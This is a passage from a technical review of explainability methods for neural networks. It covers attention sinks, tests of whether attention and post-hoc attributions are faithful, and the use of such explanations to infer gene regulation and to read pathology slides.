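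### What sinks do to a heat map

An attention sink appears as a bright stripe in a heatmap of attention weights because nearly every token attends to it. A reader who takes brightness for importance will conclude that the model based its prediction on the first word or on a separator. If the sink receives 90% of the weight, the other tokens share the remaining 10%, so differences between them are hard to see.

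Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the other weights is a simple remedy, but it removes information about whether the head was active. In the three-token example, the rescaled weights of B and C are 0.75 and 0.25. They would be the same if A had a weight of 0.99 and B and C were proportionally smaller, even though the head would then contribute almost nothing. An inactive head therefore looks as decisive as an active one in the rescaled map, and averaging many such maps gives both equal influence. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector avoids this, because it shrinks the sink without enlarging the other tokens. Learned coefficients like those in AT2 can discount heads that are usually inactive, but they are the same for every text, so they can't adjust for whether a head is inactive on a particular one.

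Deletion methods have the opposite difficulty. Xiao and colleagues (2024), cited by Ran-Milo, found that the quality of generated text collapses when software drops the sink tokens from the model's memory to save space. A leave-one-out score computed this way would rank a meaningless first token among the most important in the text. The score would correctly reflect the effect of removing the token, but it would be a poor guide to which words provided the evidence for the model's output. Replacing the first token with another word would usually give a very different score, because the new word would be in the first position and could serve as the sink.

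### Architectures without sinks

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, designers can remove them by relaxing it. One simple change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{1 + \sum_u \exp(s_u)}$$

This is equivalent to giving every head an invisible token with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros. According to Su and colleagues, it reduces attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a learned gate, so the head can switch itself off. Ran-Milo notes that models with gated attention and models based on the Mamba architecture do not have sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) keeps the sink but moves it to a dedicated token added to diffusion language models.

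Li and colleagues compared two alternatives in models with 152 million parameters. Replacing the softmax with a function that scores each token separately suppressed the sinks, but the models learned more slowly. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size also suppressed the sinks and reduced the average loss on unseen text from 2.78 to 2.74. They have not yet tested either change on a model with billions of parameters.

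Removing one type of sink can increase another. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, do-nothing sinks disappeared, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A separate channel for information that all patches share reduced the number to 0.53. All three models were about equally accurate at classifying images, so the number of sinks is a poor indicator of how well a model works.

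Some of these designs make attention maps easier to interpret than others. When the weights no longer have to sum to one, a head that contributes nothing can have small weights everywhere, and the map shows this. With gated attention, the weights still sum to one, and the head is turned off by a gate that the map leaves out. The map has no distracting stripe, but the head may have contributed nothing. To find out, the reader has to include the gate in the score, just as a reader of an ordinary transformer has to include the value vector.

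## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers judge faithfulness indirectly by checking whether explanation methods agree with one another, how the output changes when they remove the top-scored words, or whether a score has the right sign. Different tests rank the methods differently, and some have flaws that favour particular methods.

### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace treated the weak correlation between attention's rankings and those of gradients as evidence against attention. Others, including Mohankumar et al. and Abnar and Zuidema, then used the same correlation to show that they had improved attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten et al. (2021) called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and checked how well the post-hoc methods agree with each other.

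They compared LIME, integrated gradients, two fast approximations of SHAP (Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP) and DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with those on a reference input. They applied the methods to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's, on five datasets. The table gives the average Kendall's τ, excluding pairs where one method is built on the other, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP.

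| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with post-hoc methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On the BiLSTM, attention seems to agree less with the post-hoc methods than they do with one another. On DistilBERT, the post-hoc methods agree slightly more with attention (combined by rollout) than with one another. If agreement measured faithfulness, at most one of these methods could be close to faithful for DistilBERT, and the correlations could not identify which.

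Neely and colleagues also argued that there may be no single correct ranking of words. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, neither is clearly more important. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) added that heat maps that look alike can have a low correlation. For one sentence from a film review, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01 because of noise from unimportant words, a problem Jain and Wallace had already discussed.

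Low agreement can still reveal a problem when two methods are meant to compute the same thing. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but on sentences from film reviews their τ was 0.81 for the BiLSTM and only 0.04 for DistilBERT, so at least one of them is probably a poor approximation for DistilBERT. High agreement proves less, since two methods can share a bias. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT on a summarisation task, which shows that agreement varies with the task but not that either method was right.

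In 2021, Neely and colleagues advised researchers to use diagnostic tests instead. In 2022, they also recommended checking explanations against human intuition about the task, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For tests that remove words, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two measures as part of a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation ranks highest:

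$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "witty". Removing these two words lowers the probability to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Keeping only these two words lowers it to 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

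The two measures can conflict. In the review where either "dreadful" or "awful" alone produces a negative verdict, an explanation that names only "dreadful" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "awful" is still enough for that verdict. Methods that score every token don't select a fixed set $r$, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results.

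In tests of attention, gradients and LIME on networks with an LSTM and additive attention, mostly on top of BERT, LIME was best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against texts, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients and 0.037 for attention, hardly more than the 0.034 for random scores. On film reviews, attention matched human-marked evidence better than LIME did, although LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness.

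LIME has an advantage in such tests because it is fitted to the effects of removing words, and AT2's scores have the same advantage. The comparison with random scores also matters. If removing two random words in the example above lowered the probability by 0.30, most of the 0.35 drop would come from damage to the text rather than from a good choice of words.

### What removal does to the input

Many researchers, including Bastings and Filippova, have worried that a drop in the model's confidence when words are missing from a text may only show that the text is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) refine this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing the words certainly caused the drop, but the size of the drop depends partly on things that people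 do not expect an explanation to reflect, such as the random starting weights.

One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. An analyst replaces a word with the mask token and compares the model's two outputs. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it is largely an accident of the starting weights and settings, and every explanation made this way depends on that output.

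Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They removed the same random tokens each time and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that a smaller fall means the input is more familiar to the model. Blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token lowered accuracy least. Setting embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did on one dataset. Filling the gaps with words to which BERT assigns high probability, and averaging the predictions, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But a likely word can also be evidence for another answer, which would lower accuracy even if the filled-in text were familiar to the model.

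One remedy is to train the model on texts with most of their tokens removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on the reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points. Scores on the two measures of faithfulness often became worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 56 to 32 points. Much of what looked like good explanation in the ordinary model may therefore have been the model's overreaction to unfamiliar inputs.

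LIME consistently ranked above integrated gradients, on all five datasets in the main comparison, on both measures, and with both ordinary and specially trained models. But LIME and the test removed tokens in the same way. A search that tried random sets of tokens and kept the one with the best score beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so a good score can come from optimising for the test directly.

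### Checking the sign of a score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over many tokens, and they can hide an error in the most prominent one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, therefore examined only the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value. They removed it and measured the change in the model's confidence in its prediction:

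$$\Delta C = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } x^*)$$

A token with a positive score should support the prediction, so $\Delta C$, the drop in the predicted probability when the token is removed, should be positive too. The explanation fails the test if the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Suppose a model classifies a restaurant review as negative with a probability of 0.80, and attention is highest on "good". If removing "good" raises the probability to 0.88, then $\Delta C$ is −0.08 and the explanation fails.

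The table gives the average share of violations. The simpler models use a single form of attention over LSTM, convolutional or image features. The two transformers answer questions about images. Raw attention in the transformers comes from the last attention layer.

| Method | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
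| Attention times length of value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention times its gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% |

Raw attention fails because its weights are never negative. Liu and colleagues treat every weight as support for the prediction, so attention is wrong whenever the token with the largest weight counts against the prediction. The length of the value vector is never negative either, and including it helps little.

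A further experiment tested the effects of the gradient's sign and size separately. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, raw attention had 31% violations. Attaching only the gradient's sign to each weight reduced this to 16% without changing the top token. Multiplying by the gradient's size alone reduced violations to 15%. All the scores were still positive, so this gain came from other tokens ranking highest. On AG News, the size helped more than the sign (7% violations against 18%). Multiplying by the full gradient left only 2% and 3% violations on the two datasets. Raw attention therefore fails partly because it lacks a sign and partly because it often picks the wrong token.

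Someone who uses attention only to find influential words, whether they count for or against the prediction, could fairly object that the test evaluates a claim they never made. But readers of a heat map usually take a highlighted word as a reason for the prediction. Methods that assign a sign can also get it wrong, and gradient times input did no better than chance in the transformers.

### ICE: comparison with random words

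*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested explanations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged the sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) and long reviews (IMDB), decided whether one sentence followed from another (e-SNLI), and sorted news items into four topics (AG News).

For each of 500 texts per task, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest. They then calculated how much of the original prediction survived. If $s$ is the model's score for its prediction,

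$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{top tokens kept}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

In one example, the text is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The score is 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty one and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive", so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. Repeating the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size gives the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. An explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

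They removed the other tokens in two ways. Deletion shortens the text. Infilling keeps the text at its normal length by replacing the tokens with ones from other examples, after filtering out words that point to a particular answer. As with deletion, the result is hardly natural English. In the illustration, infilling produces "gorgeous a seductive an", and the score drops to 0.61.

The table gives win rates under deletion, in per cent, with attention first and gradients second.

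| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
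| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons, including all seven on SST-2. Serrano and Smith found the opposite in most of their recurrent networks. The two methods were usually closer on the long IMDB reviews.

The explanation did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 settings, 14 with gradients and 4 with attention. In the sentence about the gorgeous movie, the gradient for Llama 3.1 ranked "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. The tendency to rank words at the start of a sentence highly resembles the position bias that Kamp and colleagues found in ModernBERT. However, half of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50%, which is about the margin of error, so only about nine settings provide good evidence that the explanation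 was worse than chance.

Replacing deletion with infilling changed some results substantially. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than chance, while that of gradients barely changed (83.7% and 83.4%). The two methods therefore look about equally good with deletion, but gradients are far ahead with infilling. On IMDB, infilling instead raised the same model's attention win rate from 71.3% to 91.8%, perhaps because deleting four fifths of the words in a long review does more damage than replacing them. Basu and Chakraborty set 55% as the lowest win rate that counts as evidence of faithfulness, and attention crossed that threshold in 5 of 28 settings when they changed the removal method. For Qwen on e-SNLI, attention's win rate was about 77% with both methods, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than either result alone.

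A third method, replacing words with an "unknown" token, lowered attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9% in a smaller test on GPT-2 and put it behind gradients. Basu and Chakraborty excluded this method because it makes text generators produce degenerate output. Their decision is reasonable, but the drop shows how much the result depends on which altered inputs an analyst considers acceptable.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Across five versions of the SST-2 prompt for GPT-2, the difference between the methods ranged from 10.7 points in favour of attention to 11.8 in favour of gradients. GPT-2 is a poor test case, though, because explanations of guesses, even if faithful, are a weak basis for comparing methods. With the standard prompt, it was right on only 52% of these two-way choices, and on e-SNLI it did no better than guessing.

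The win rates had no detectable relation to plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top 20% of tokens overlapped with the words people had marked as evidence. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and method. With about 400 texts per model, the data could not rule out a correlation of up to about 0.14, but a strong one is unlikely. On this task, at least, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

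*ICE* covers only a few of the available methods. Its attention score for language models is the plain average over all layers and heads, which AT2 and similar corrections were designed to replace. It compares this score with one post-hoc method, a simple gradient score. Integrated gradients needed too much memory for models with 7 billion parameters or more, and the main comparison has no results for LIME, SHAP or LRP. The results therefore show that averaged attention often beats a simple gradient, but not that attention beats post-hoc methods in general.

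The additional tests on BERT included LIME and integrated gradients, and the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset. On SST-2, LIME retained 0.62 of the prediction, compared with 0.40 for attention and 0.39 for integrated gradients. On IMDB, LIME retained 0.18 and integrated gradients retained 0.52.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero, which avoids a sharp cutoff between kept and removed tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods with high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient methods about 20 and attention 17. Random scores then beat every established method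 on the sufficiency version of the test.

To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $a$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which keeps their order but lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.34. They repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the averages over five datasets. Higher scores are better on both versions, unlike in *ICE*'s predecessor *ERASER*, where low sufficiency is good. The attention weights here come from the last layer only.

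| Method | Keeping top tokens, Llama 8B | Keeping top tokens, Mistral 7B | Removing top tokens, Llama 8B | Removing top tokens, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
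| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

When the test keeps the top tokens, every method beats random scores, and attention and the gradient methods differ very little. When the test removes those tokens, attention appears to do worse than random on Llama, but only because of one dataset, BoolQ. Results on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with about 0.3 to 0.8 on the other four datasets, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without it, attention averages 0.57, the three gradient methods 0.54 to 0.55, and random scores 0.50.

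Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients and value vectors. It has the best average scores when the test removes tokens, but not when the test keeps them. Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, so part of its lead may come from that choice.

The test removes tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, which was one of the harsher removal methods in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the inputs more natural. Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps the attention weights at their original values, so that removing a token removes its content without redistributing its weight. In this version, the gradient and gradient times input beat attention on average for both models when the test kept the top tokens.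 We would expect this if attention's advantage elsewhere comes partly from finding tokens whose removal changes the other weights.

### Rankings that survive a change of test

No overall ranking of methods holds consistently. The most stable result is that attention usually beats gradient methods when language models classify sentiment. *ICE* found this on SST-2 with both deletion and infilling. Huang and Chan found it on SST-2 and IMDB, for both smaller models, whether they deleted tokens in order of score, added them back, or kept a controlled amount of text. The two studies used different attention scores, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the ranking did not hold for one of the GPT-2 prompts or in several of the controlled tests that removed the top tokens.

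On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages, the order is mostly reversed. All four gradient-based methods that Huang and Chan tested beat attention for both models, whether tokens were deleted or added back. Someone who tested only one task would therefore recommend a different method depending on which they chose, attention for sentiment or gradients for BoolQ.

The type of network can matter more than the test. Liu and colleagues applied five measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and their own sign test. Gradient times input beat raw attention on all five in the simpler models but lost on all five in the transformers. Results from the recurrent networks in the early debate are therefore a poor guide to language models, even when the test is the same.

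LIME outperforms gradient methods in several tests of BERT-based models, but not on IMDB in *ICE*. All these tests resemble the way LIME is computed. None of them measures how a model responds to slight changes in the input, which is the subject of the impossibility theorems.

A published ranking helps someone choose a method only if the model, the task and the way of removing words are close to their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing each new case with at least two ways of removing words and comparing the results with those for random sets of words. With 50 random sets, this takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score, or roughly 15 minutes per model and dataset on one graphics card.

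## When explanations are read as findings about the world

Scientists often want to use explanations to learn about the world as well as the model. A network that predicts well may have learned something about cells or tumours that nobody has noticed, and biologists and doctors have examined both attention weights and post-hoc scores in the hope of finding it.

Suppose a model of gene activity has a large attention weight between genes A and B. A biologist could conclude that the model represents a link between the two genes, that it uses this link for a given prediction, or that A regulates B in living cells. Each claim needs different evidence. To show that the model represents the link, a researcher only has to find a pattern inside it that matches known links better than chance. To show that the model uses the link, the researcher has to change the relevant part of the model or its input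 and see the output change. Showing that A regulates B requires data from cells.

A model can represent a link without using it for a particular output. It can also rely on a link that holds only in its training data.

### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Some genes code for proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. Biologists call the full set of these links a gene regulatory network, and mapping one by experiment is slow. The transformers scGPT and Geneformer were trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. They treat a cell as a text whose tokens are genes, so their attention heads compute a weight for each pair of genes. The developers of both models present mapping regulatory networks from these weights as a key application.

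Kendiukhov tested such maps in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (February 2026). The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Kendiukhov first compared the weights with TRRUST, a catalogue of known regulators and their targets. In human brain cells, layer 13 of Geneformer's 18 reached an AUROC of 0.694, while an average over all layers reached 0.543. In another analysis, the first layer matched known contacts between proteins best (0.64) and layer 15 matched known regulation best (0.75). Geneformer therefore seems to represent some regulation.

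However, simpler properties of the genes explain much of the match. In K562 leukaemia cells, attention's AUROC for catalogued links fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after Kendiukhov removed what general statistics of gene activity could predict, while the AUROC of plain correlation between the two genes' activity fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Attention also scored about 0.63 against randomised networks in which each gene kept its number of links.

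Attention's success seems to depend more on properties of single genes, such as how active or variable each one is, than on co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together. Controlling for the correlation between each pair of genes left 97% of the late layers' match with TRRUST intact. The title of the February paper, however, attributes that success to co-expression.

### Predicting the effects of a knockdown

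Biologists can turn down one gene in a cell and record which other genes change. If attention weights point from a gene to its targets, they should be higher for the genes that changed than for those that did not. Kendiukhov tested this on 280 such knockdowns in K562 cells, using layer 13 because it had matched the catalogue best in the brain data. The table also covers an experiment that turned genes up instead of down, and knockdowns in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina.

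| Score for each candidate gene | K562, gene turned down | K562, gene turned up | RPE1, gene turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.55 | 0.748 (layer 15) |
| Correlation with the altered gene | 0.703 | 0.65 | 0.658 |
| Candidate's variance alone | 0.881 | – | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene statistics combined | 0.895 | – | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these | −0.0004 | – | +0.0001 |

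In K562 cells, attention did no better than correlation. It did worse than each of three single-gene statistics (variance, average activity and how often the measurement misses the gene), which scored 0.81 to 0.88. Adding attention to these statistics did not improve on the statistics alone.

The success of variance reflects the test as much as it reflects attention. Variance ranks the candidate genes in the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It does well because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others. A score could therefore identify real regulation and still add little on this test.

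The main counter-evidence comes from RPE1 cells, where attention beat correlation at every layer Kendiukhov reports, by 0.09 at layer 15 but by only 0.036 at layer 13, the layer chosen in advance. When Kendiukhov compared each responsive gene only with unresponsive genes of similar activity and variability, the lead nearly disappeared, with attention scoring 0.568 and correlation 0.561. Attention's original lead therefore came mostly from reflecting properties of individual genes better than correlation did.

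Which score did better also depended on which genes were included as candidates. For 418 of the RPE1 knockdowns, correlation did slightly better (0.723 against 0.699) with about 3,300 candidates, but much worse (0.593 against 0.762) with the 2,000 most variable genes. Because the result reversed when the candidate list changed, it is weak evidence that either score shows which genes regulate which.

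Kendiukhov narrowed the claim in the version published in July, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The paper treats recovering catalogued links and predicting knockdown effects as separate tasks, because a cell may compensate for the loss of a real regulator, and a gene may respond only through intermediaries. For nine regulators with enough known targets, attention weights in layer 13 ranked direct targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine were above chance. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 regulators was 0.559, with wide variation. The weights can therefore carry some information about direct regulation, at least in some cells, even though they add nothing to knockdown prediction.

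The July version also includes a test of whether the procedure can detect useful links at all. In simulated cells with planted links, adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, which shows that it can. But the simulation rescaled every gene so that its variance was uninformative. This made the planted links much easier to detect than links in real data, where single-gene statistics already provide most of the predictive power. Kendiukhov accepts that attention may contain a signal about direct targets that is too sparse to affect the result.

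### Switching off the heads that look regulatory

Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, because matching a catalogue cannot show that a model uses what it represents. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each matched TRRUST. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 did not significantly lower the AUROC for knockdowns, which was still 0.701 with 50 heads off. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it from 0.704 to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concluded that regulatory-looking heads matter less than random ones, and that the relevant information is spread across the network.

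The February supplement weakens this conclusion. Switching off 50 random heads changed the AUROC by only 0.0002, so the drop from switching off 20 may reflect which heads were sampled.

A more serious problem is that Kendiukhov calculated the AUROC from the attention weights that remained after the intervention, not from the model's output. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score of layer 13. Switching off all of layer 14, or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, did not change the AUROC at all, as one would expect if those parts come after the point where Kendiukhov read the weights. The heads that match TRRUST best tend to be in late layers, so many of them probably could not have affected the score.

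The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether Geneformer uses these heads. In a more informative side check, Kendiukhov replaced the heads' attention with equal weights, which changed the model's own output about 23 times as much for the top-ranked heads as for random ones. The change was small in absolute terms, but it suggests that the model relies on the top-ranked heads for the task it was trained on.

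In July, Kendiukhov added a similar experiment on scGPT in three tissues. Allowing for variation between random samples, switching off the 20 top-ranked heads did about as much damage as switching off 20 random ones. This experiment also measured how well attention matched the catalogue, so it has the same limitation.

### LRP on a network with known regulation

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (November 2026), Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues used LRP, which passes a chosen output score back through the network to the inputs. They began with two kinds of model that identify a cell's type, scGPT and Cell2Sentence. Cell2Sentence models are language models that read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity.

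The genes with the highest LRP scores matched biologists' lists of marker genes much better than the most active genes did. For 22 subtypes of blood cell, the match was also better when the model had identified the cell correctly. This is evidence that the models use known markers, but LRP scores were largest near the start of the gene list, where the most active genes are. This pattern alone does not establish whether a model relies on a gene's identity or its place in the list.

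A gene's score also depends on the rest of the cell. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined pairs of subtypes that share two markers. The shared markers alone contributed almost nothing to telling the subtypes apart. Most of their relevance came from combinations with other genes, which a list of top-scoring genes would not show.

The harder test was whether LRP could recover regulation. Real cells come without a complete regulatory network to check against, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a network they had specified themselves. Each gene had ten regulators, chosen at random, with random signs and strengths. If $x$ is the vector of gene activities, it changes over time as

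$$dx = (Ax + b + \gamma)\,dt + \text{noise}$$

The entry $A_{ji}$ is how strongly gene $i$ pushes gene $j$ up or down, $b$ sets the normal level of each gene, and $\gamma$ is the experimenter's intervention. Its direct effects are $A\gamma$. The cell settles where the pushes balance, so the total effect is $-A^{-1}\gamma$.

Direct and total effects can differ even in a chain of three genes. Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2 with strength 2, gene 2 activates gene 3 with strength 0.5, and each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. An intervention of size 1 on gene 1 eventually raises the activity of the three genes by 1, 2 and 1. Gene 3 changes as much as gene 1, although gene 1 affects it only through gene 2. Someone who reads every change as direct regulation would wrongly infer a link from gene 1 to gene 3.

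Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained scGPT from scratch on simulated cells and attached a second network, STATE, to predict the effects of interventions. The combined model learned the main responses but not the exact levels. Its average error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell.

They then computed two kinds of LRP score, which measure how much each gene's predicted activity depended on the input that encodes the intervention and on the altered gene's normal activity before the intervention.

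The intervention scores are good evidence of what the model used. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the intervention input, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, and the resulting changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the LRP scores. These scores recovered the network about as well as the model's own predicted changes did, and slightly better for total effects. The scores for the altered gene's normal activity identified direct links modestly better than chance but did not recover the signs of the effects or the total effects.

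How impressive this looks depends on what it is compared with. In the table, "few links known" means the analyst knows only whether the altered gene directly regulates each of the six most changed genes.

| Known links | Comparison | Result for LRP |
|---|---|---|
| All | Actual changes in the simulated cells | Much worse at recovering the network |
| All | Rewired networks, same number of links per gene | Better at recovering direct links |
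| Few | Untrained models, early in training | Better, while the model's predicted changes were not |
| Few | Random targets, or interventions swapped at random | Clearly better |
| Few | Rewired networks, same number of links per gene | No better |

An analyst who knew few links and checked only against random targets would have wrongly reported that LRP had discovered regulation. The rewired networks show that LRP had picked out genes that respond strongly, without distinguishing direct targets from the rest. When all the links are used as the reference, the same kind of rewiring supports a modest claim about direct links. Biologists who work with real cells, however, usually know few of the links.

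Neither study shows that LRP recovers regulation better than attention, because neither compared them on that task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested no attention scores on the simulated network, and Kendiukhov tested no LRP. The only direct comparison measured how faithfully each method explains the models' identification of cell types. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed genes from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two output curves. In scGPT, the area was about 5 for LRP and 0.9 for attention rollout. In the two Cell2Sentence models, rollout did about as well as random scores. These results favour LRP as an account of what the models use, but they are not evidence about regulation.

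*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* reports that, in a model of gene activity in blood, genes ranked high by attention tended to rank low on other measures of their effect on predictions, with correlations as low as −0.57. Several of the genes with the most attention were correlated with markers of many unrelated blood cell types, so attention may have followed a technical difference between samples, even though a list of such genes could look biologically sensible.

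### Heatmaps over tissue slides

Images of pathology slides are too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts each one into thousands of patches. One network turns each patch into a vector, and a second combines the vectors into a prediction for the whole slide. Researchers often colour the patches by attention weight to check that the model relies on tumour tissue or to search for new signs of disease.

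In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) compared these maps with five post-hoc methods in 60 settings, using every combination of ten datasets, two patch encoders and three kinds of combining network. They tested each map by removing patches from both ends of its ranking, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did with genes. They argue that removal is fair here because the models accept any number of patches. Removing patches is less disruptive than deleting words from a sentence, but a slide with all its tumour tissue removed may still be unlike anything in the training data.

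Averaged over all settings, the best method was to run the model on one patch at a time. Its mean rank was 1.8 out of 7, counting random scores as the seventh method. LRP followed with 2.1 and integrated gradients with 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often close to random, although it was more competitive in classification tasks.

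The simplest of the three networks only takes an attention-weighted average of the patches. A patch on its own has a weight of 1 in this network, so the single-patch method captures the content that an attention map omits. LRP ranked first in the transformers, where patches exchange information.

Post-hoc maps are not always more faithful than attention maps. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, Rahnfeld, Naouar and colleagues (2025) compared explanations of a vision transformer that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They deleted the top-scored regions first and measured the area under the output curve, where lower is better. Attention rollout scored 0.441 and integrated gradients 0.646, while two masking methods, RISE and ViT-Shapley, scored 0.229 and 0.187. Integrated gradients was less faithful than rollout on this test even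 though its map looked more sensible to a pathologist, who found that it picked out individual tumour cells while rollout highlighted empty background.

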